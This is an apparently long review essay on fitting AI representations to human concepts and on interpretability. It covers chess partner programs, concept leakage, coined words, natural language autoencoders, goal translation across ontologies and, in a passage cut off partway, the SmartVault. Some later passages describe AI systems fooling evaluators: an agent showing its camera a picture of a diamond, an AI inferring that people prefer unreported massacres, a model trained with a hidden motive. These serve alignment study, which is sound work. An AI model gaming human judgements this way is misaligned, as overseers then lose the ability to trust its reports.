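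But a student network might improve just by copying a stronger network, without any help from human judgements. The preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) separates the effect of copying from the effect of human adjustment when measuring agreement with people. An ordinary image classifier agreed with people's odd-one-out choices 35% of the time. After copying SigLIP without the human adjustment, it agreed 47% of the time, and after copying the adjusted version, 60%. About half of the improvement came from SigLIP's original representation of images. Researchers need to compare recognition between students of the adjusted and unadjusted teachers before they can credit human judgements with improving it.

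Another comparison in the preprint helps explain what the human data added. The researchers reweighted each student's final activations without changing its parameters, as they had done for the teacher. In a smaller version of SigLIP, this raised agreement from 43% to 61.5%, almost the 62.5% achieved by full retraining. The smaller SigLIP apparently already had the information but arranged it differently. The ordinary classifier reached only 45% by reweighting, so its final activations probably lacked some of the information people use, or held it in a form that reweighting couldn't recover.

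### What it costs

Sharing human concepts, unlike copying human errors, need not make a model less accurate, but whether it does depends on the method. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which simple ways of fitting networks to human similarity judgements made them worse at other tasks. A later method, which preserved the network's arrangement of closely related pictures, avoided this loss. Networks fitted with another method, DreamSim, were better at counting objects and outlining them in pictures.

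The results are more mixed for models that also use language. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (October 2026), E, Du and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3-VL model on human odd-one-out choices and on reasons for them. The participants had not been asked for their reasons, so the researchers inferred them using 66 dimensions, such as "metallic", that earlier work had derived from such choices. For each set of three pictures, they removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probability of the human choice. They treated the dimension whose removal changed this probability most as the reason, and a language model turned it into a written explanation.

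The models were tested on 453,642 human choices held back from training. The table gives percentages before and after training. For the human choices, the original models reasoned step by step. MMMU consists of university-level questions about pictures and diagrams, and MMBench tests a broad range of visual skills.

| Size (billions of parameters) | Agreement with people | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
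| 4 | 53.4 → 56.8 | 48.4 → 51.6 | 83.0 → 81.4 |
| 8 | 52.3 → 57.0 | 50.7 → 54.2 | 83.9 → 83.9 |
| 30 | 55.4 → 56.2 | 53.2 → 57.6 | 87.4 → 83.9 |

All three models improved on one general test and declined on the other, although the 8-billion-parameter model declined by only 0.05 points. The training mixed 80,000 examples based on human choices with 228,000 general ones, so the human data may not be responsible for either change. The largest model's results are the least encouraging, because it gained less than one point in agreement with people and lost 3.6 points on MMBench. Its agreement also remained well below the 69% the researchers take as the limit.

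Telling a model the right human concept did not work as well as training it. When E and colleagues told the untrained 4-billion-parameter model which dimension had mattered most for each choice, its agreement with people fell from 53% to 49%.

### Partners and teachers in chess

Chess offers a more direct test than similarity judgements of whether people work better with a human-like system, because programs have long been much stronger than people and there are millions of recorded human games to learn from. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen, Jon Kleinberg and Ashton Anderson introduced Maia, a network trained to predict the move a person would play rather than to find the move most likely to win. They trained nine versions for different skill levels, each on 12 million online games. Maia chose the same move as the human player about half the time, while the strong programs Stockfish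 and Leela did so in roughly 35% to 45% of positions. Each version was best at predicting players near its own level. Maia-2, introduced in 2024, covers all levels with one network and improved the predictions by about two percentage points.

Karim Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues then used Maia to study partnership. In one of their games, a strong program played on the same side as a weak version of Maia, which stood in for a human partner, and chance decided which of them made each move. Leela was the stronger player on its own, but teams led by Leela lost to teams led by programs designed around the weaker partner, because a good plan is little use if the partner is likely to ruin it on the next move.

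The better partners made strong moves that took account of what their partner would probably do, rather than imitating human play. In 2019 Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment with real people, using a cooperative cooking game. Programs trained only with copies of themselves coordinated poorly with people, while programs that had practised with a model of human players did better. In both games, the helpful system represented human behaviour without having to imitate it.

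In chess teaching, Stockfish can identify a losing move, and Maia can predict whether players at the pupil's level often choose it, which would help a teacher decide what to explain. A pupil who learned by copying Maia, however, would copy the mistake too. Maia's success at predicting moves also doesn't show that people who train with it improve faster. Showing that would require comparing the progress of people who train with different programs. People can also learn from a program that doesn't play like a human, as grandmasters did when they learned ideas from AlphaZero.

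### Errors in the concepts themselves

Human concepts can contain mistakes and prejudices, and a model that adopts them may spread these further. Suppose most people judge a whale to be more like a shark than like a cow. A network fitted to their judgements will place whales near sharks. If a user then gives it one example, a shark labelled "breathes water", the arrangement that helped with the lizard may well lead it to apply the label to whales, which breathe air.

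If participants tend to see a woman in a white coat as more like a nurse than a surgeon, a network trained on their choices will probably make the same mistake with new photographs. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that models trained to match human representations may reproduce or even amplify social biases. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that human judgement is flawed and that perfect agreement with it may not be desirable.

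The way the teacher was built suggests a partial answer. Reweighting SigLIP's activations left the originals unchanged, so a system could keep both sets, using the reweighted one to interpret what people say and the original one to make predictions. Retraining the whole network gives less protection, because it alters the activations that might have corrected the mistake. Even with both sets, the system would still need a way to choose between them, and the original set won't help if the network learned the same prejudice from its captions.

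### Whose concepts?

People differ in their concepts as well as their perceptions, so researchers who fit a model to human judgements have to decide whose judgements to use. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested their networks on new choices among three pictures, made by 473 people recruited online, all fluent in English and aged between 18 and 50. When the pictures came from quite different categories, one person's choice matched the majority of the others 62% of the time, while the retrained networks matched the majority 66% to 69% of the time. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that an average of people's judgements may not represent any of the individuals behind it.

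Using probabilities instead of majority choices preserves some of the disagreement but doesn't show its source. Suppose 60% of answers pair the whale with the shark and 40% pair it with the cow. Perhaps 60% of people always choose the shark, or perhaps each person chooses it 60% of the time. A model trained on the percentages alone can't distinguish these cases, although knowing who is asking would help only in the first.

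Even the same people may group things differently depending on how long they look. Rajabi and colleagues tried to identify which of 200 pictures a person was seeing from electrical signals at the scalp. Each picture appeared for only a tenth of a second at a time. They succeeded 21% of the time with DINOv2, a widely used vision network, and 42% of the time with a version fitted to human judgements by DreamSim. Two other ways of making networks more human-like helped much less. The researchers suggest that the DreamSim judgements capture first impressions, such as shape and colour, while the other methods use human data that reflect longer and more careful viewing. If so, the choice of human data should depend on the task as well as on the people.

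One response is to fit models to individuals. McIlroy-Young and colleagues retrained the chess model Maia on the games of particular players, and the retrained models predicted those players' moves several percentage points more accurately than the general version did. This approach will be harder to use outside chess, because few people leave records of thousands of decisions that show what they mean by "fair" or "similar".

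Rane and colleagues emphasise that people also adjust to one another as they talk. A listener who hears "apple" and imagines a red one can switch immediately when the speaker says it is green. A model could do the same if it represented both kinds of apple and kept track of which one the speaker had in mind. If it had learned only the average apple, it could make much less use of the correction.

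## What each choice means for explanation

A model that shares people's concepts can describe its answers in words they know, but the description may still be wrong. An explanation of a model's answer should match what the model computed, be true of the world, and make sense to the person who asked, and it can meet any two of these requirements without meeting the third.

Take the network that recognised collapsed lungs partly by the chest drain doctors insert to treat them. Suppose it correctly labels an X-ray "collapsed lung" and a doctor asks why. The table compares three possible replies.

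| Reply | Fits the network | True of the world | Doctor understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "There is a drain, and a drain means that the lung is still collapsed." | Yes | No | Yes |
| A full list of the network's weights and activations, with the share of past X-rays with this score that showed a collapsed lung | Yes | Yes | No |

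The list of weights is accurate but doesn't help the doctor. The reply about the edge of the lung is medically sound, but it would lead the doctor to trust the network with the next patient, who has no drain yet. The reply about the drain is more useful, because a doctor knows that a lung can expand again while the drain is still in place and will see that the network's rule is faulty.

Giving a model human concepts makes its explanations easier to understand, and training it to represent the world as it is makes them more likely to be true. Neither choice ensures that the explanations describe how the model works, since anyone can write an explanation that is plausible and even true of the world without looking inside the network.

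Looking inside a model is not always enough to explain its answer either. Many methods highlight the pixels that most influenced the answer. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a network that labels a picture of a red sports car "positive". The highlighted pixels cover the car, but they don't show whether the network responded to a car, the colour red or sportiness, so nobody can predict how it will label a red bus.

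### Building human concepts into a model

One way to get an explanation that both fits and makes sense is to force the model to reason in named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, one part estimates a short list of concepts that people have chosen, and another part calculates the answer from those estimates alone. The calculation is usually a weighted sum, so that a person can follow it. A model that grades arthritic knees might use

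grade = 2 × narrowing of the joint + 1 × bone spurs.

In an invented example, the estimates are 0.8 for narrowing and 0.5 for spurs. The grade is 2.1, and the explanation is that narrowing contributed 1.6 and spurs 0.5. A radiologist who thinks the joint looks nearly normal can change the narrowing estimate to 0.2, which lowers the grade to 0.9.

This design requires people to label every concept in the training pictures, and the model can't use anything missing from the list. If the list contained only the signs that radiologists grade, the model could not use anything the knee-pain network detected that the grades left out. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, which predicted radiologists' knee grades about as well as ordinary networks did but made more mistakes identifying bird species. The knee result is unsurprising, because radiologists work out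 the grade from the same signs that the model had to estimate.

The explanation may also match the model's actual reasoning less closely than it appears to. Suppose a model must tell cats from dogs using only "has a tail" and "has fur". Both animals usually have both, so it should do no better than chance. But the model estimates each feature as a number rather than a yes or no. If it gives a typical dog 0.97 for "has a tail" and a typical cat 0.93, it can use that small difference to tell them apart. The stated reason, that the animal has a tail, is true and easy to understand, but the model has used something else about the animal. Researchers call this concept leakage.

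Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by choosing a question to which the named concepts are irrelevant, then comparing the best possible predictions with and without the model's estimates:

Λ = (average log-probability given to the right answer, using the estimates) − (the same average without them).

If cats and dogs are equally common, a predictor with no information gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores −1 bit. Suppose another predictor uses the estimates to answer with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. It scores −0.72 bits on average, so 0.28 bits have leaked.

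Accurate labels don't prevent this. In one experiment, researchers used fully labelled pictures to train a network to estimate the shape and size of a small white figure, which was always in the centre. When figures later appeared near the corners, the network's estimates of shape and size also contained information about position.

### When a model's concept matches a person's

Leakage shows that a model's variable can have a familiar name without having the familiar meaning. Marconato and colleagues therefore define what it takes for the name to be deserved. Imagine a person who has a knob for each of their concepts and can watch the model's variables as they turn the knobs. The variables are aligned with the concepts if they meet two conditions:

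- Each variable responds to only one knob, however the person sets the others.
- Turning that knob up always moves the variable's average value in the same direction.

Every concept must also have at least one variable that matches it. In symbols, each variable has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Hᵢ, Nⱼ),

where Hᵢ is the one human concept that it matches, Nⱼ is random noise, and μⱼ either always rises or always falls, on average, as Hᵢ increases.

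Suppose the person thinks about the painted tiles in terms of the paint's reflectance, R, and the light falling on a tile, E. A variable equal to 100 × R is aligned with the concept of reflectance. A variable equal to the light leaving the tile, E × R, is not, because it changes with both the paint and the light. A variable equal to (R − 0.5)² responds only to the paint but fails the other condition, because it falls and then rises as the paint becomes lighter. For example, it equals 0.04 at reflectances of both 0.3 and 0.7. A model may hold several copies of one concept, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

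The definition compares the model with a particular person, not with the causes of what that person sees. Most people can use the redness of an apple to judge whether it is ripe, but few know the biological processes that ripen it. A model with variables for those processes might predict ripeness better but be harder for a shopper to follow. It could still be aligned with a botanist's concepts. Similarly, an explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial" may be what a doctor needs but mean nothing to the patient.

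Marconato and colleagues conclude that perfect alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for a person to understand an explanation. Even with perfect alignment, the person may be distracted, confused or overloaded with information. Perfect alignment is also unnecessary because people communicate well with concepts that match only roughly, and only the concepts that appear in the explanation have to match. A model that judges the ripeness of apples needs to share our concept of red, but not our concept of blue.

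Alignment also doesn't guarantee that an explanation fits the model. Researchers often leave a network as it is and train a separate program to translate its activations into human concepts. The translated concepts may match a person's perfectly and still misrepresent what the network computed. However, a reliable translation is easier to learn when the network itself is aligned. Learning to translate ℓ yes-or-no concepts may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples if the network is unaligned, but only a number proportional to ℓ if it is aligned. For 20 concepts, an unaligned network may need up to about a million examples and an aligned one a few dozen.

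Builders who don't want to constrain a network's internal representation can use human concepts only in its explanations. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that a system may use any internal representation as long as it can explain itself and take advice in terms its users already have. In one of their projects, a user asks why a system chose one plan instead of another. The program samples the system's behaviour, builds a small model of the task from concepts the user has supplied, and uses that model to answer. If it can't find an answer, the user's vocabulary probably lacks a necessary concept. The program can then ask for more concepts or, where the system's abilities exceed people's, may have to teach the user new ones.

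If a program can't find an explanation using the concepts it has, the failure is a useful warning that a concept may be missing. But with enough concepts to choose from, the program may find an explanation that covers the cases it sampled even though the real reason needs a new concept, and the gap may go unnoticed.

### Ideas that people can learn from a machine

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses a diagram by Been Kim with two overlapping circles, M for the concepts machines have and H for those humans have. Most research on explaining networks is about the overlap, for instance using probes for familiar concepts. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished expert players, and may have come from a concept in M but outside H. The program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people had not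 thought of, but nobody has yet worked out what it was.

Chess has provided a better-understood case. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play. They worked in four steps:

1. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished the line of play it preferred from lines it rejected. Each such direction was a candidate idea.
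2. They kept only the ideas that another program could learn. After training on positions that illustrated an idea, the other program had to do better on new positions involving the same idea.
3. They compared the activation patterns that arise in AlphaZero's games with those from human games, and kept ideas that the human games did not already contain.
4. They gave four grandmasters positions to solve, then showed them AlphaZero's choices and part of the search behind them, and finally tested them on new positions.

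All four players had won world championship titles, and all four did better after studying the ideas. They studied examples and the continuations that AlphaZero had considered, without being given names or definitions. People can therefore learn at least some concepts from a machine whose training had nothing to do with human understanding. Once people learn these concepts, they belong in the overlap of Kim's circles.

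The grandmasters' success doesn't show that people can learn the ideas the study filtered out. The study kept only ideas that another program could learn from examples, and people are likely to be able to learn those too. The test for novelty compares games, so an idea that players know but seldom get to use could count as new. Only four players took part, and they studied for a short time, so practice may also account for some of their improvement.

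### Coining words

Grandmasters who have learned an idea from examples still can't easily discuss it if it has no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose giving machine concepts new names, as chess players named the "fork" and the "pin". A new name also makes people less likely to assume that a machine's concept matches a human one. When OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that it responds to what people mean by sentiment. A label like "sentiment-M" would remind everyone that the match is probably imperfect.

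One objection is that existing words are enough, because a description can be as long as needed. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description may exist, but reply that people could hardly talk about houses if they had to describe one every time. They also acknowledge that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it.

Several of the same researchers tested the idea in October 2025 in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). They added an invented word to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. A language model first converts each word it receives into a list of numbers. The researchers trained the list for the new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example contained a question, a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer", and an answer. The answers all shared one property,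 such as being a single sentence long.

They scored each word by how far it moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

score = (result with the word − usual result) / (result in the examples − usual result).

Across seven properties, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, the average was 92%.

The researchers also asked the model what the new word meant. Nobody had trained it on a definition, so it might have made up its reply. To check, they replaced the new word in the request with the reply and measured whether the model still behaved the same way. Descriptions that a stronger model compiled from many such replies scored 83% on average. Single-word synonyms averaged only 39%, even when the researchers took the best one for each property.

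The model suggested an odd synonym, "lack", for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap to the training examples. The word worked even better on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. A person asked for a lack answer would probably be puzzled. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

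People already have the concept behind "lack", which is brevity, but the word's ordinary meaning doesn't match its effect on the model. This is awkward for anyone who wants explanations, because "lack" passes a test of whether a description fits the model's behaviour but doesn't explain that behaviour to a person. Descriptions also need to be tested for whether people understand them correctly.

Another experiment came closer to a machine concept. The researchers trained a new word to describe answers that a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. The property has an exact mathematical definition, but a person can't reliably recognise it by reading. Of Gemma's answers, 67% had the property when the researchers used the new word, compared with 28% when they gave it five examples instead. So a coined word can let people ask for something they can't reliably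 recognise, which gives them control without much understanding.

### Putting activations into words

Instead of adding words one at a time, researchers can try to translate whole activations into ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this at the AI company Anthropic with two modified copies of the language model they want to explain. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, less than 500 tokens long. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

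‖h − AR(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, earning a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

This formula doesn't require the description to be readable. In early experiments, some pairs began producing garbled text that still allowed good reconstructions. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by another model, and penalise the verbalizer for departing too far from its starting point. They also checked the finished descriptions for hidden codes by shuffling their points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

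The researchers report the fraction of variance that survives the round trip:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that always gave the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

The descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the question mentioned vodka, which suggested that the model had guessed the user's native language. So the researchers looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found some.

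Editing a description of a model's activation can also change what the model does. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", the description mentioned "rabbit" before the model began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something the model used, since editing it should not otherwise have let the researchers control the rhyme.

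Many details in the descriptions are false. In the rabbit example, the description included a line about someone wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean history, a description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General claims about the topic were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring points in the text were more often true. Longer training did not noticeably reduce the errors.

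Readers can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods. When a program had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model, access to the descriptions raised its success rate from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%. This is an improvement, but the descriptions are still far less dependable than a direct translator's account of the model's own representations would be.

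There are two reasons not to treat the missing 20% to 40% of the variance as the share of the model's concepts that English can't express. The score roughly doubled during training while the language stayed the same, so English could express much of what was missing at the start. A short text also can't carry thousands of precise numbers, even if each number has a simple meaning. For example, "warm" may describe a temperature accurately but lose the difference between 24.1 and 24.6 degrees.

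Variance also measures size, not importance. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, one that reflects the exact wording of the prompt and has a variance of 9, and one that determines whether the model will refuse the request and has a variance of 1. A description that conveyed only the wording would recover 90% of the variance, and one that conveyed only the refusal would recover 10%, although the refusal is what most people would want to know. In the experiments, the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 recovered less variance than those for two smaller models, yet did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information that the researchers knew to be relevant. This comparison is only suggestive, because the three models differ in other ways.

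The recovered share has a similar problem. A false detail related to the topic can help the reconstructor, so a good score does not mean that the description will give readers true beliefs.

### Concepts that nobody can express

Whether such concepts exist is the subject of a more speculative proposal. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. They let M stand for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own. The xeno-representations are whatever remains:

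X = M \ H.

This H is narrower than the human circle in Kim's diagram, because it leaves out human concepts that the model lacks.

To show how much room there might be for X, Pierucci and colleagues count possible properties:

1. At any moment, part of a network is in some state, given by its activations. Treat the number of possible states as infinite.
2. Any set of states defines a possible property, which the states in the set have and the others lack.
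3. By a theorem of Georg Cantor's, there are too many such sets to arrange in a numbered list, even an endless one.
4. Finite descriptions can all go in a numbered list, for example with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order.
5. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

Real networks have a finite number of states, so every property has some description, but it may be impractically long. Twenty units that are each on or off have 2²⁰ states, or about a million, and therefore 2 to the power of about a million possible properties. Describing nearly any of these properties with 26 letters and a space would take more than 220,000 characters, about the length of a short book.

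The counting is correct, but it applies to any system with enough states. A mercury thermometer can be in infinitely many states if we treat the height of its mercury as continuous, and most sets of heights have no finite description. This does not show that thermometers respond to indescribable properties of the weather. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that their argument concerns possible properties, and that it is an open empirical question which ones trained models use.

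There is also a stronger reason why the argument can't show that xeno-representations exist. A trained network draws every distinction by a calculation with a finite number of weights, each stored with a finite number of digits. Anyone who writes out the calculation has described the distinction, so no such network can compute a property that has no finite description. The description could still be like the list of weights in the X-ray example, complete and true but incomprehensible. We can't settle this by counting, because whether people can understand a description depends on how it is organised and what they already know.

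The paper's argument about research methods is more persuasive. A probe can find only a concept that someone has named, so the success of many probes doesn't show that models contain mostly familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the model instead. Researchers would look for an internal pattern that recurs across many inputs, change it, and see whether the output changes consistently. They would try to say what the pattern means only after these tests. A candidate for an unfamiliar concept would be a pattern that passes the tests but that every attempted description fits badly.

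One hypothetical example is a model feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music, and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. "Something overturns an expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be using a more precise relation that we have no word for.

Researchers would also have to rule out more ordinary explanations before accepting a candidate for X. Networks often store several features in overlapping directions. A direction that responded to both dogs and Tuesdays could recur reliably and affect the output, and no single label would fit it, but both concepts would be familiar. People may also be able to learn a concept that nobody has today. Before the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas, those ideas would have looked like good candidates for X. To show that a concept is beyond human reach, and not just new, researchers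 would have to try hard to teach it and fail.

### Are more capable models harder to explain?

If models keep acquiring concepts that people lack, their internal features should become harder to interpret as the models improve. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested a similar prediction on six vision networks in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). Two of the networks had learned from pictures labelled by people. The other four were foundation models, which learn from large collections of unlabelled or captioned pictures and underlie many applications.

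The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. They then showed people pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant areas highlighted. In one task, participants clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to appear. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table shows how well participants located the features, where chance is 50, and how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

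| Network | Learned from | Locating features | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Participants understood the features of ViT-B best on both measures, better than those of all four foundation models, which are about the same size. They were most confident about DINOv2, although they located its features least accurately and agreed least about what those features were. A researcher who relies on feeling that they understand a feature could therefore choose the wrong model.

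In the six networks that Colin and colleagues studied, greater capability did not make explanation easier. They conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, because none of the correlations between them was statistically significant, but six networks are too few to support that conclusion. The correlation between a network's accuracy at outlining objects and how well people's descriptions matched its features was −0.77, which would be a substantial trade-off if it held up in a larger sample. The method may also favour networks trained on labels, since the researchers selected the features that mattered most for sorting pictures into labelled categories.

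Two other properties predicted the scores better. People found features easier to interpret when the features responded to a small area of a picture, such as a wheel, instead of being spread across the scene. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, was among the most capable networks and did much better than DINOv2 at locating features. Networks also tended to be more interpretable when they grouped broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. Agreeing with people about fine visual distinctions made no clear difference, and neither did attending to the same parts of a picture as people do.

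Training a model to match human perception may have a benefit separate from accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained networks on human odd-one-out choices, which most changed how the networks arranged broad categories. If that arrangement is what makes features understandable, people should find the retrained networks easier to interpret than the originals. Researchers could test this by showing participants features from the same network before and after retraining, which would avoid comparing six networks that differ in many ways at once.

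## What each choice means for goals and honest reports

People can try to use a model even if they can't interpret its features. They might give it a goal, such as keeping a diamond safe, and later ask whether it has succeeded. The goal has to refer to something the model represents, and the answer has to translate what the model represents into people's concepts.

### Finding the diamond again

Diamond is a good test case because it can be defined exactly, as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. The problem assumes vast computing power and leaves out ethics, but it is still hard.

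*Ontology identification* explains why, using the example of an agent whose programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. The agent models the world as a list of atoms. Each entry gives a number for the kind of atom, such as 6 for carbon, and lists the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can write the goal as a short program that counts the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s.

The agent then discovers protons, neutrons and electrons, and replaces its list with a more accurate model. The new model has no entries numbered 6, so the program counts no diamonds in any possible future, and the goal gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another. A person would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, but the program has no instructions for doing this. The ontology identification problem is to find what a goal refers to in a model whose form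 the programmers did not foresee.

The programmers could require the agent to keep modeling the world as made of indivisible atoms. It would then have to explain the results of quantum experiments in those terms, and its simplest explanation might be that an enormous computer made of such atoms simulates a quantum world and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer, with unpredictable effects on ours. So the goal can lose its intended meaning even if the agent keeps the programmers' ontology.

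Defining diamonds by their appearance doesn't work either, because the agent could put a picture of a diamond in front of its camera. Defining them as "whatever causes pictures of diamonds" is better, but those causes include the photographer as well as the stone. The agent could ask its programmers when it is unsure, but it would first have to find them in its new model.

Some translations also require a decision that the original goal doesn't settle. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds, like ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. Someone who had never heard of neutrons could not have said whether it should count. The article compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we know which parts of a human mind it has and which it lacks.

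New physics is a dramatic example of the problem, but probably not the most common one. An agent with limited computing power wouldn't track every atom. It would look for ways to represent a diamond that take less computation, and each change in representation could break its goal.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a procedure for this. An agent has an old model, for which its programmers wrote the goal, and a new one that it considers more accurate. Each model has a finite list of states, and gives the probability of moving between states after each action and of each sensor reading in each state. The procedure works as follows:

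1. Guess a map φ from new states to old ones, and a map ψ back again. Either map can divide a state between several others by giving each a probability.
2. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. Measure how far this is from the new model's own prediction.
3. Do the same in the opposite direction, and compare the models' predictions about the sensors too.
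4. Adjust both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible.
5. Give each new state s the average value of its old counterparts t:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map matches the ends with the ends and divides the new middle place almost equally between the two old middle ones. The new right end is therefore worth 1 and every other place 0, as we would expect.

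Whether dividing a state makes sense depends on what the goal meant. For example, if the old goal had been to stand at the second place from the left, the new second place would be worth 1 and the middle place about 0.5. These values are reasonable if the goal was to stand roughly a third of the way along, but treating the middle place as half right makes no sense if the goal was to stand on a mark painted on the floor.

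de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and large models would take too much computation. Even for the corridor, the search reached several different answers from different starting points.

Another difficulty is that the map depends only on how states lead to one another and to sensor readings. Suppose the old model distinguishes a real diamond from a perfect fake, but none of the agent's actions or sensors could ever reveal which one it has. A map that swaps the two states then has exactly the same mismatch as the correct map, so the agent might end up guarding the fake.

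### Values that refer to a person's own model

De Blanc's programmers wrote the goal down in a known model, but nobody has written down the model in which people's own goals make sense. Wentworth discusses the consequences in *The Pointers Problem*. For example, people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. Happiness is a latent variable that people infer from faces and words. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, such variables correspond to in the world or in another system's model.

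An AI can fail by learning people's estimates instead of what they care about. Suppose it shows someone pictures from possible futures and asks for a ranking. Some of these futures contain a massacre. The person ranks them low if the pictures include news reports of it, but notices nothing wrong if the massacre goes unreported. The AI may conclude that people prefer massacres to go unreported.

The AI could ask people to rank its actions instead of pictures, but they would have to predict what those actions would do. Someone from the Middle Ages, for example, could hardly rank two plans for genetic engineering. The AI also can't learn everything people value by watching how they behave. Most of us care whether strangers we will never affect are happy, but our choices can't show how much we care.

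All this assumes that there is a fact that the person's estimate could get wrong. Wentworth's counterexample is someone who wants ghosts to really be happy, even though ghosts don't exist. An AI that predicts the world with this person's model will make the same mistakes, while an AI with a better model may have no variable for what the person values.

Many concepts, such as "tree", refer to patterns that any good model could use, and the theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which two models must share such a pattern. "Ghost" doesn't refer to such a pattern, so the best a translation method can do is report that it found no match. What should happen next depends on the person. Someone who left out food for the ghosts of their ancestors may decide that remembering the ancestors was what mattered, or may stop leaving food. If the method always returned its closest match, the person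 wouldn't get to make this choice.

A capable language model may already know what people mean by "diamond" or "happy", in which case ordinary English could identify the right variables. This argument is good for simple objects but weaker where people leave things out, as when someone asks for a power station design and assumes it should be safe to live near. Even a model that can work out what someone means might not act on it, or use it when answering questions.

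### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore the problem of getting honest answers from an AI in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI guards a diamond there by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. The AI includes a predictor, which takes the camera's recent footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos that do.

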